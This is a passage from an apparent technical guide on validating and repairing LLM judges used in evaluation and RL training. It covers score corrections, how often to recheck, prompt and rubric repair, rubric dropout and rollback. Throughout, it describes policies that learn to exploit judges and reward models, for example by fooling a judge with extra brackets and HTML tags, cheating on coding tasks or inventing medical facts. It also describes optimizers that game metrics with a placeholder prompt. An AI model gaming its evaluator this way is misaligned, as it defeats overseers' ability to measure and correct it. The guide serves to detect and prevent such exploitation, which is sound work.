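Targeting can greatly reduce the labelling needed to find a failure if the team samples the outputs where it occurs. Suppose the outputs with the same failure all score in the top 5%. One in five of the outputs in that top 5% then has the failure, and labelling 20 of them gives a 99% chance of finding at least one case. Once the team knows what the failure looks like, it can find out how common it is by searching all the outputs or checking the random part of the sample.

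### Correcting the reported score

Fresh random labels can also correct the judge's reported score, and the correction can be large. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models that flatter their users, a judge found inappropriate agreement with the user in 52% of 299 outputs. Three annotators labelled the same outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts and, by majority vote, found it in 44%.

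One method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It is the correction that Lee and colleagues apply to judges. Let $\hat p$ be the share of outputs that the judge passes, $q_1$ the share of good outputs that it passes and $q_0$ the share of bad outputs that it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes the earlier formula for the pass rate that a judge reports and solves it for $\theta$, the true share of good outputs:

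$$\hat\theta_{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's J.

The other method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe it as using the labelled sample to measure the judge's average bias and subtracting that bias from the judge's score on everything else:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}=\hat p+(\bar h-\bar s).$$

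Here $\bar h$ is the share of the labelled sample that people pass, and $\bar s$ is the share of the same sample that the judge passes.

For example, suppose the judge passes 86% of 10,000 outputs, and people label a random 200 more. They call 160 good and 40 bad. The judge passes 152 of the good ones and 16 of the bad ones, so $q_1$ is 0.95, $q_0$ is 0.60, $\bar h$ is 0.80 and $\bar s$ is 0.84. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is (0.86 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 83.6%, and the PPI estimate is 0.86 + (0.80 − 0.84) = 82%.

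The two methods are more alike than they look. With these labels, both start from the human pass rate and adjust it by some multiple $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's two pass rates:

$$\hat\theta=\bar h+\lambda\,(\hat p-\bar s).$$

PPI uses a $\lambda$ of 1. PPI++, a tuned version, sets $\lambda$ to the value that makes the estimate most precise. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1/J, which is 1.82 here.

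| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimated share of good outputs | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 80.0% | ±5.5 |
| PPI | 1 | 82.0% | ±4.8 |
| Tuned PPI (PPI++) | 0.64 | 81.3% | ±4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, fresh error rates | 1.82 | 83.6% | ±7 |

The four estimates are compatible. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is the least precise because dividing by J magnifies the noise in the labels. In this example, it is less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge.

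Reusing error rates from an old validation set in the Rogan–Gladen correction saves labelling, but if those rates have changed, the corrected score can be less accurate than the uncorrected one. Suppose the judge failed 90% of the bad outputs in the old validation set because the old policy made obvious mistakes. Using 0.90 for $q_0$ instead of the current 0.60 gives (0.86 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 89.4%. This is above the uncorrected score of 86%, while every estimate from fresh labels is below it.

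Old labels are safe to reuse for this correction if only the share of good outputs has changed. Lee and colleagues simulated this case by fixing the judge's error rates and giving the labelled and test sets different shares of good outputs. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the PPI estimate became biased because the judge's average bias depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. However, a team most needs to check the simulation's assumption that error rates stay fixed, because a stronger policy can change them by making mistakes that are harder to spot.

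Fiedler shows how badly this can go when comparing two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
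| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same judge error rates for all the models made a small lead look like a large deficit, and the true value fell well outside the interval. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed that false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI got the direction right but overstated the lead, so none of these methods fully corrected for such a poor judge.

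Sharing error rates between two models can distort their comparison even when the judge looks equally good on both. On mathematics questions, the difference in J between the two models was within the noise and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval −15.6 to −3.0). Fiedler recommends reporting any corrected score with the source of the labelled outputs, the number of labels, the judge's two error rates and their uncertainty. If those figures look bad, the team should make a weaker claim instead of trying other formulas until one gives a better answer.

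The Rogan–Gladen correction is also unreliable when it is based on very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for a film catalogue came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had more labels. Its judge decided whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point, and was right on 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. The study varied these error rates when calculating its intervals, so the intervals include the uncertainty from having few labels. It still had to assume that the same rates held across all 65,704 pairs.

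Tuned PPI is the better default when a team has human labels for a fresh random sample of the current policy's outputs. If it has only old labels, it can report a Rogan–Gladen estimate as provisional and say which policy the error rates came from. Both methods correct the average score but leave individual verdicts unchanged, so a policy trained on the judge's scores still receives every mistaken reward.

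### How much labelling a judge can save

Judge scores are so cheap that a team might hope to need only a handful of human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a limit. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's pass/fail verdicts and the human labels. Even with unlimited judge scores, the best unbiased method makes each random human label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

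labels. In the worked example, $\rho^2$ is 0.36, so the limit is 1.56. With 10,000 judged outputs, the 200 human labels are about as informative as 310 would be on their own.

Their main result is that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades, meaning that the judge agrees with people no more often than the model produces good outputs. Such a judge can cut the number of labels needed by at most half.

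This limit applies even when agreement is high. If 90% of a policy's outputs are good, a judge that passed every output would agree with people 90% of the time but save no labels. A more useful judge with the same 90% agreement might catch every bad output and wrongly flag an equal number of good ones. Each human label would then be worth 1.8 labels without the judge, which is still less than two.

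In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the limit calculated from real judges' verdicts stayed below two, often well below, even for some judges stronger than the model they graded. The exception was leading models judging the far weaker Llama 2 7B. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof applies to judges of any generation.

If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on savings rises from twofold to fourfold. That could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a strong model grades a cheap one. A judge that gives probabilities instead of pass or fail also helped a little.

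Other results suggest that for open-ended work, a judge often reduces the number of human labels needed only slightly. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human choice on 68% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If each side won half the time and the judge's mistakes were evenly split, adding the judge's labels to 100 human labels would give about the same precision as 116 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on similar comparisons. For all seven, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave a less precise estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. This is common because the correction needs a very accurate judge. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right about 85% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone when the true score is 50%, and about 93% of the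 time when the true score is 90%.

Once the judge has scored a few thousand outputs, scoring more barely improves the corrected estimate, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human labels. When the goal is to cover more kinds of request, it is still sensible to follow Anthropic's advice in its documentation on building tests and prefer many automatically graded questions over fewer graded by hand.

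### When raters disagree

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls agreement among people the practical ceiling for a judge on subjective rubrics. At least two people should independently label part of every fresh sample to measure their agreement on current outputs.

The highest agreement rate a judge can reach depends on whether it is compared with one rater or with a majority. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of outputs. A perfect judge would agree with either rater 90% of the time, and with the majority of three raters 97% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with the majority more often than two raters agree with each other, even if it is no more accurate than a single rater.

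Averaging human ratings can also make a judge seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) compared its judge with the average of three people's scores on 198 outputs. The judge correlated more strongly with that average than individual raters did with each other, probably because averaging removes some of each person's noise. For a fair comparison, a team can leave out one rater at a time and compare both that rater and the judge with the remaining raters.

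Disagreement tends to grow as outputs become more alike. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons of answers from Meta's chatbot. Their helpfulness model picked the same answer as people in 81% of pairs where people had called one answer significantly better, but in only 55% where the difference was negligible. Human raters also agreed less with each other when the chatbots they were evaluating were closely matched. Because a better policy may produce more of these close pairs, a team should report agreement separately for outputs on which raters were unanimous and outputs on which they split. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the judge's mistakes were concentrated on outputs that also divided the annotators.

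Raters can also agree with one another and be wrong. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated human annotators who tended to make the same error on an item. Among judges that did not share this tendency, more accurate judges agreed with the annotators less. If a judge disagrees with a unanimous group of raters, it helps to have an expert review a few of the cases before changing the prompt.

### When to check again

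Some events call for a check immediately, but not all of them require new labels.

| Event | What the team needs |
|---|---|
| New judge model or edited judge prompt | New verdicts on the most recently labelled outputs |
| New policy, or more training of the old one | New labels on its outputs |
| New product, customers or data | New labels on the new kinds of request |
| New raters or guidelines | New labels on some old outputs, to see whether the standard has moved |

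Replacing the judge needs the least new human labelling because, as Fiedler notes, a team can run the new judge on outputs that people have already labelled. This works only while those outputs still represent what the current policy produces.

The policy changes continuously during training, so the team has to decide how often people should check its outputs. Scheduling checks by training steps is simple, but the experiments described earlier don't indicate a safe interval.

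KL divergence measures the change more directly. A team with access to the policy's probabilities can estimate how far the policy has moved since humans last labelled its outputs, and run a check whenever the divergence passes a set threshold, though there is no established value for it. A policy can learn to exploit the judge while barely moving, so it is safer to use KL divergence to schedule a check earlier than to postpone one.

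If nothing has changed, five checks in one run, each at the 5% level, have about a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Lowering each check's level to 1% keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a drop from a known 90% to 80% then takes 108 labels instead of 69. The betting methods for anchors can also handle repeated checks.

Scheduled checks help catch changes that no one announces, such as a gradual shift in what users ask. Labelling a few outputs every week costs about the same as labelling a large batch every quarter, but it can reveal an obvious failure months earlier and keeps the raters in practice. *EuroExec* (2026), which had business experts assess models' answers to executive decision tasks, warns that a new group of evaluators would give different numbers and that the original experts become harder to reach over time, so a team that waits a year between checks may have to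 change its raters.

The best-documented schedule from a large laboratory is an old one, which Meta used for Llama 2. Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions of the chatbot, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike its training data. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch as a test set, enough to measure accuracy to within about three percentage points. It also included answers from both the previous and new versions in the next batch, so it could use the same labels to check that the new version hadn't got worse.

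Touvron and colleagues didn't see the reward and human preferences diverge, and suggest that the repeated updates may have helped. They didn't run a version without the updates, so this is a guess. The schedule also served a different purpose from a spot check, because Meta was retraining its reward models on the new labels. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, whereas a team with a judge prompt needs only enough labels to measure agreement.

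Current guidance is less specific. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends calibrating model-based graders closely against human experts, and frequently for research tasks, where quality is subjective. It says occasional human review is enough once the grading system is robust. It also advises teams to read a sample of transcripts every week and to save systematic human studies for calibrating graders or judging subjective outputs.

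Reading a few transcripts each week can reveal a new kind of failure, but detecting a five- or ten-point drop in the judge's agreement with humans requires occasional calibration on a larger blind sample. Neither Meta nor Anthropic bases its interval on data about how quickly agreement declines, and none of the experiments described here compares different intervals, such as weekly and monthly.

Until such evidence exists, a team can base the interval between checks on how much damage it could tolerate. If the judge scores 10,000 outputs a week, a quarterly check could leave about 130,000 scores in doubt. That may be acceptable for an internal dashboard, but not for a filter that controls what users see. The team can then check more often if agreement with human reviewers drops, and less often if it holds for several checks and the policy, the judge and the requests haven't changed.

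## Repairing the prompt, the rubric or the training run

When a check fails, the right repair depends on what has changed. If the provider has replaced the judge model, the team can calibrate the new model, rescore outputs with it, or keep it out of use. If the judge misreads the policy's new outputs, the team can change the judge's instructions. If a policy in training has learned to exploit the judge, the team may also have to undo some of that training.

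| Repair | What it can fix | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the judge prompt | Errors on a new kind of output, or an outdated standard | Verdicts on outputs the judge used to grade correctly |
| Change the rubric during training | Missing criteria, or criteria that every answer already meets | Comparisons between earlier and later scores |
| Retrain a judge that was trained on labels | Poor accuracy on the current policy's outputs | The judge's independence, if the new labels come from the judge itself |
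| Stop training or roll it back | Exploitation the policy has already learned | Real progress made since the chosen checkpoint |

### Rewriting the judge prompt

*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeatedly rewriting a judge's prompt can keep the judge in agreement with people while its inputs change. The system stores each judge score with the matching human score. A controller decides when to revise the prompt, a dispatcher picks a revision method, a sample selector picks the stored cases to learn from, and an optimizer writes the new prompt.

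Each run used a stream of 500 turns from German and English shopping conversations. People had rated the turns from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, and the judge's error was the average distance between its ratings and the mean human ratings. The system revised the prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. The researchers simulated a change in the outputs by abruptly changing the mix of low-rated and high-rated turns after turn 214.

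One revision method changes only the rubric. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, reads some of the stored cases and writes 12 candidate rubrics, half from scratch and half by editing the current one. The system tests all 12 and the current rubric on labelled development cases and keeps the best. The table shows medians of three runs for a medium-sized version of this method, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, on streams that began with low ratings.

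| Items | Error with the optimized rubric | Compared with the untouched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 164–214, before the shift | 0.37 | 58% better |
| 215–265, just after the shift | 0.66 | 12% worse |
| 266–417, after one more revision | 0.69 | 11% better |
| 418–500, after the last revision | 0.52 | 25% better |

The optimized rubric went from 58% better than the untouched prompt to 12% worse for two reasons. Its error nearly doubled, and the figures imply that the untouched prompt's error fell from about 0.88 to 0.59, so that prompt happened to suit the new mix. After item 265, the optimized rubric's error didn't fall, and the rubric came out ahead again only because the untouched prompt got worse.

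The choice of development cases may explain the slow recovery. By default, the system tests candidates on the cases it learned from at the previous revision. At item 265, those were items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. The system first tested candidates on cases from after the shift at the item 417 revision, and the error then dropped to 0.52. A team that revises its prompt after a shift therefore needs labelled cases from after the shift both to write candidates and to choose between them.

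Other methods were steadier. One rewrote the instructions and then chose new examples, and its prompt was 51% better than the untouched prompt before the shift, 21% better just after it and 27% better at the end. Kleinkop and colleagues tested six methods on each of two judge models through the shift, and all twelve combinations beat the untouched prompt by the end. But the best method differed between the two models, so a team can't simply copy another team's choice.

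The researchers also replaced the fixed schedule with a trigger that revised the prompt when the recent average error passed a threshold. The most sensitive version averaged the error over the last 20 labelled turns and used a threshold of 0.4. The rubric method's overall error was 0.47 with this version, 0.53 with the fixed schedule and 0.56 with the least sensitive version. Because 0.47 is above the 0.4 threshold, the most sensitive trigger probably fired almost as often as it could, up to about 25 times instead of six. The benefit may therefore come more from revising often than from revising at the right moment.

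All of this assumed that a reliable human score arrived immediately for every turn. A team that labels 1% of its outputs would need 2,000 outputs to fill a 20-label window, and some of its labels would be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case in which wrong labels led an automatic optimizer to damage a contract-review prompt. A data-import bug had marked some contracts with missing tax clauses as compliant. The prompt's tax rules produced answers that disagreed with those labels, so the optimizer deleted the rules.

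### When rewording isn't enough

Wahi also spent six rounds trying to improve a judge that rates code quality from 1 to 5. The test set had 54 repositories with reference scores.

| Round | Change to the judge prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 | 0.69 |
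| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions in interface code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, with the same rubric | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi argues that rubric text is only advice, which a judge model can underweight or ignore. In one case, the code silently discarded every error, and the judge described this favorably as "defensive". The judge had identified the code but misinterpreted its effect, so telling it to look more carefully would not have helped. The round 6 change instead reordered the output format so that the model has to write its reasons before it can choose a score. When the score comes first, the model picks a number and then justifies it.

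This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Round 6 matched only three more repositories than the original prompt. The edits in rounds 2 to 5 changed the total by at most two, too little to show whether they helped or hurt. Two of those edits targeted specific defects that may occur in only a few repositories. People had scored only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to agree with them had scored the other 39.

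The starting prompt may also explain why rewriting helped in PromptOps and not here. The PromptOps judge began with an automatically generated prompt that nobody had fitted to the raters, so even learning how the raters used the scale would have reduced its error. A judge prompt that has already been revised several times has less to gain. Honeycomb's judge, for instance, already wrote its critique before its verdict. If new wording no longer helps, a team can change the output format, switch to a stronger judge model or stop using the judge for the outputs it misreads.

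### Changing the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can become less useful as a policy learns. Some criteria become saturated, meaning that every answer to a request meets them. Under GRPO, a saturated criterion has no effect because only differences between those answers count. The policy may also develop faults that no criterion covers. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains research agents, uses evolving rubrics because static ones don't adapt as the policy finds new evidence or new ways to behave.

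Several systems from October 2026 limit how much of the rubric can change at once. *RARE* (2026) replaces only saturated criteria. The judge scores the same answers on the replacements, and the policy learns from these scores and the existing scores on the remaining criteria. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria based on the policy's errors but preserves what the original rubric was meant to require. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) turns recurring failures into new criteria, which go through a probation period before use. It makes a criterion dormant when the failure stops appearing and can reactivate it if the failure returns, which is safer than deleting it.

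After a rubric changes, a falling score may not mean that quality is falling. In one *HarnessRL* (2026) run, the average reward fell from 100.0 to 32.8 between steps 130 and 260 while a separate measure of quality rose from 58.1 to 61.0. The system had replaced easy criteria with harder ones. To compare two rubrics fairly, *HarnessRL* applies both to the same recorded answers. A team that changes its rubric should also start a new series of scores, as it would after replacing the judge model.

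Automatic edits can be faulty. *EvoRS* (2026) found that many of a policy's answers contained word-count tags or leftover template text and that some of them still got high rewards, so it added a penalty. Another attempted repair asked the judge to list an answer's flaws and treated an empty list as a pass, so every answer passed when the judge's output yielded no flaws. The system detected this by replaying the new rule on stored answers. *AMARIS* (2026) instructs its rubric-editing model to avoid drastic changes while training is going well, because they can destabilize the policy.

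### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at every training step. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied reference scores on benchmarks not used in training.

Without dropout, the largest policy's reference score in medicine peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the reference score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

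With dropout, the reward counts only the criteria that remain. All answers to a request share the same reduced rubric, because otherwise their scores wouldn't be comparable. To see why this might help, suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points. One leads on a single criterion worth 4 points, and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first is always either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. In general, for a dropout rate $f$, the variance of the lead is

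$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's lead on that criterion. A trick that satisfies one heavily weighted criterion therefore earns a much noisier reward than broad improvement does. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, without claiming to have proved that it is the mechanism. Since the average lead stays in proportion, dropout doesn't remove the incentive to use the trick.

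The results for the 8-billion-parameter policy fit this picture.

| Reference score (%) | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, best checkpoint | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best checkpoint | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 7 points but barely changed the best ones, so it mainly helps when a team trains for too long. Stopping at the right time helped more. In science, the best checkpoint of the policy trained without dropout scored 10 points higher than the average late score with dropout. Even the run with 50% dropout had fallen 16.4 points from its peak by step 600.

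The gains were less consistent for smaller policies, and dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine was slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse than changing nothing, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. Each setting was run only once, and the reference judge was another language model.

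Dropout is less effective when several criteria state nearly the same requirement. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together.

If a judge prompt has no list of criteria to drop from, a team can vary the prompt itself. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, can pick a judge prompt at random for each call so that the policy can't adapt to a single one. By the same reasoning as for dropout, all answers to the same request should be judged with the same prompt. The team also has to validate every prompt in the rotation. No comparable experiment shows how much rotation helps.

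### Updating a judge that was trained on labels

A team that uses a reward model as its judge can retrain it as the policy changes, either on the old labels or on new ones.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels. Their method, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the weight is

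$$w=\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

They trained a policy, retrained the reward model with these weights and continued training the policy. A larger reward model acted as the reference. On a summarization task, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three such stages, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training. For chatbot answers, the gains were only about 3 points.

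The weighting may account for little of this improvement. The method also resets the KL penalty at each stage, so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also had to flatten the weights to keep them stable, raising them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a million times more likely would count at most 1.4% more. Their comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained without weights, which would have isolated the effect of the weighting.

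Collecting new labels is a more direct solution. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of collecting new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Although RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preferences in this study came from a larger reward model. Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a sample from all rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

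Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even though the reward model had new data. The policy had only 410 million parameters and the reward models up to 160 million, so the result may not hold for much larger models. The result is still a reason not to assume that a better judge will repair a policy that is already overoptimized.

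*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to update the reward model without collecting labels. After each policy update, the method trains the reward model on pairs of answers to the same request, assuming that the new policy's answer is better than the old policy's. It filters out pairs that the current reward model confidently ranks the other way. On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark judged by GPT-4, the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. Repeated training with a fixed reward model reached 47.2%.

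The assumption fails when the new policy scores higher by exploiting the reward model, because the reward model then learns to prefer the exploit. Shi and colleagues keep the checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time, but these safeguards don't rule out the problem because the same reward model determines which policy wins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a less visible form of exploitation. It concludes that human preference data is still necessary.

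Unlabelled outputs are also a poor substitute for labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) used unscored essays to adapt a reward model from short arguments to full student essays. The model's correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, but training on scored essays gave 0.86.

A judge that is only prompted has no weights for the team to retrain, but some of these lessons still apply:

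- The team should revise the prompt using labels from earlier policies as well as the current one. An old label still describes its output correctly, unless the human standard has changed.
- Importance weights for single answers would be too unstable for a small validation set. The team can instead weight each kind of output by its current share when it compares candidate prompts.
- The team shouldn't treat the newer policy's answers as correct examples without human labels, because that would write the policy's tricks into the prompt.

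### Stopping or rolling back the run

Because exploitation raises the training score, a team should use a separate reference score to choose which checkpoint to keep. That score should come from people or, failing that, from a judge that the policy wasn't trained on. If the team can't get reference scores often, it can use the self-internalization gap to help choose which checkpoints to examine.

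*EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping training when a separate evaluation has declined several times in a row, and keeping the best checkpoint from before the decline. Requiring several declines prevents one noisy result from ending a healthy run. In simulations, the rule stopped 1.5% of healthy runs slightly early. The training curves were synthetic, and those for exploited runs were modelled on the results of Gao and colleagues, so real runs may be less regular. With a check every 20 steps and a limit of three declines, the rule would have stopped the untreated medical run in *Rubric Dropout* at about step 300 and returned to step 240.

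Reusing the stopping step from an earlier run isn't a safe substitute for these checks. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied coding policies that learn to cheat and found that the step at which cheating takes over varies substantially, even between repeated runs of the same setup.

The checkpoint with the best reference score may already contain some exploitation, because real progress can outweigh a bad habit for a while. The team may accept harmless padding, but if the policy has learned to invent medical facts, the team should return to a checkpoint from before the behavior spread, even if this lowers quality elsewhere. They can find that checkpoint by comparing outputs from successive checkpoints.

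*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends returning to the last clean checkpoint, doubling the KL penalty and adding the exploit to the reward model's negative examples. If the judge is a prompted model, the team can add the exploit to its prompt as a failing example. This may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues rewrote their judge prompt several times and GPT-OSS-120B was still fooled. If the judge still has the same weakness, restarting the policy from a clean checkpoint would probably lead to the same result.

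Evidence on the KL penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found it no better than stopping early. But in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics fooled a small judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge had the correct answers. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and a penalty on the size of the training gradient worked better. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of exploitation worked better than a KL penalty. A team can try a stronger penalty after rolling back, but it still needs to run the same checks.

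### What to do with the old scores

Whether the team must discard the faulty judge's scores depends on how it used them. In GRPO, each score affects one update, and that effect stays in the policy's weights even if the team later corrects the stored score. The team has to return to weights from before the harmful updates or accept what the policy has learned.

Training data selected by a faulty judge can be used again, so the team should rescore the candidates with the repaired judge and repeat the selection. This applies whether the judge chose the best of 16 answers for fine-tuning or ranked pairs for preference training. The rescoring must include the rejected candidates, because the faulty judge may have rejected the best ones. A policy already trained on the old selection needs retraining from an earlier checkpoint.

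A team can also reuse old scores by accident. *AgentTune* stores scores by task, output and criteria. A team using a system like this could change the judge model, or parts of the prompt outside the criteria, and keep receiving the old judge's scores unless it clears the store. The old scores are still worth archiving with the judge's version, because they help the team find when the problem began. None of the studies described here compares discarding old scores with keeping them, so this advice is based on how the training methods work.

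### Testing the repair

A team can't use the labels that revealed a failure to confirm the fix, because those labels become development data once it revises the prompt to fit them. Wahi's judge matched the reference on 80% of the 15 repositories used for tuning but only 51.9% of all 54, which implies about 41% on the other 39. The model-written labels may account for some of that gap, but the tuning result clearly overstated how well the judge would do on other repositories.

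Each repair therefore needs as many new held-out labels on the current policy's outputs as any fresh check would. If training then resumes, the policy will change again, and the team will need another sample. Wahi's optimizer receives only the overall pass rate on held-out cases, not details of the failures, which keeps those cases usable for longer.

A regression test on old cases can reveal damage that the new labels can't show. Suppose a new prompt corrects 12 of 40 verdicts on a new kind of output but spoils 6 of 200 on the old kinds. If the new kind makes up 10% of outputs, the repair adds 0.10 × 30 = 3.0 percentage points of agreement and removes 0.90 × 3 = 2.7, for a net gain of only 0.3 points. If the six new errors are all harmful outputs that the judge now passes, the repair has probably made things worse. Old kinds of output can also become common again, and if the prompt was fitted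 only to the latest cases, its errors on the old kinds would be found too late.

The test should also cover the code around the judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, an optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, and the parser gave every unreadable reply a score of 3. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the placeholder prompt. Counting unreadable replies as failures would have prevented this.

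A proposed edit needs to be run even after it has passed review. In about 50 rounds of optimizing the prompts of the systems being judged, Wahi's setup reversed six edits that a language model had reviewed and approved, because they lowered the measured pass rate. One had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. A team should keep the previous judge prompt and its settings until the new prompt has passed both tests.
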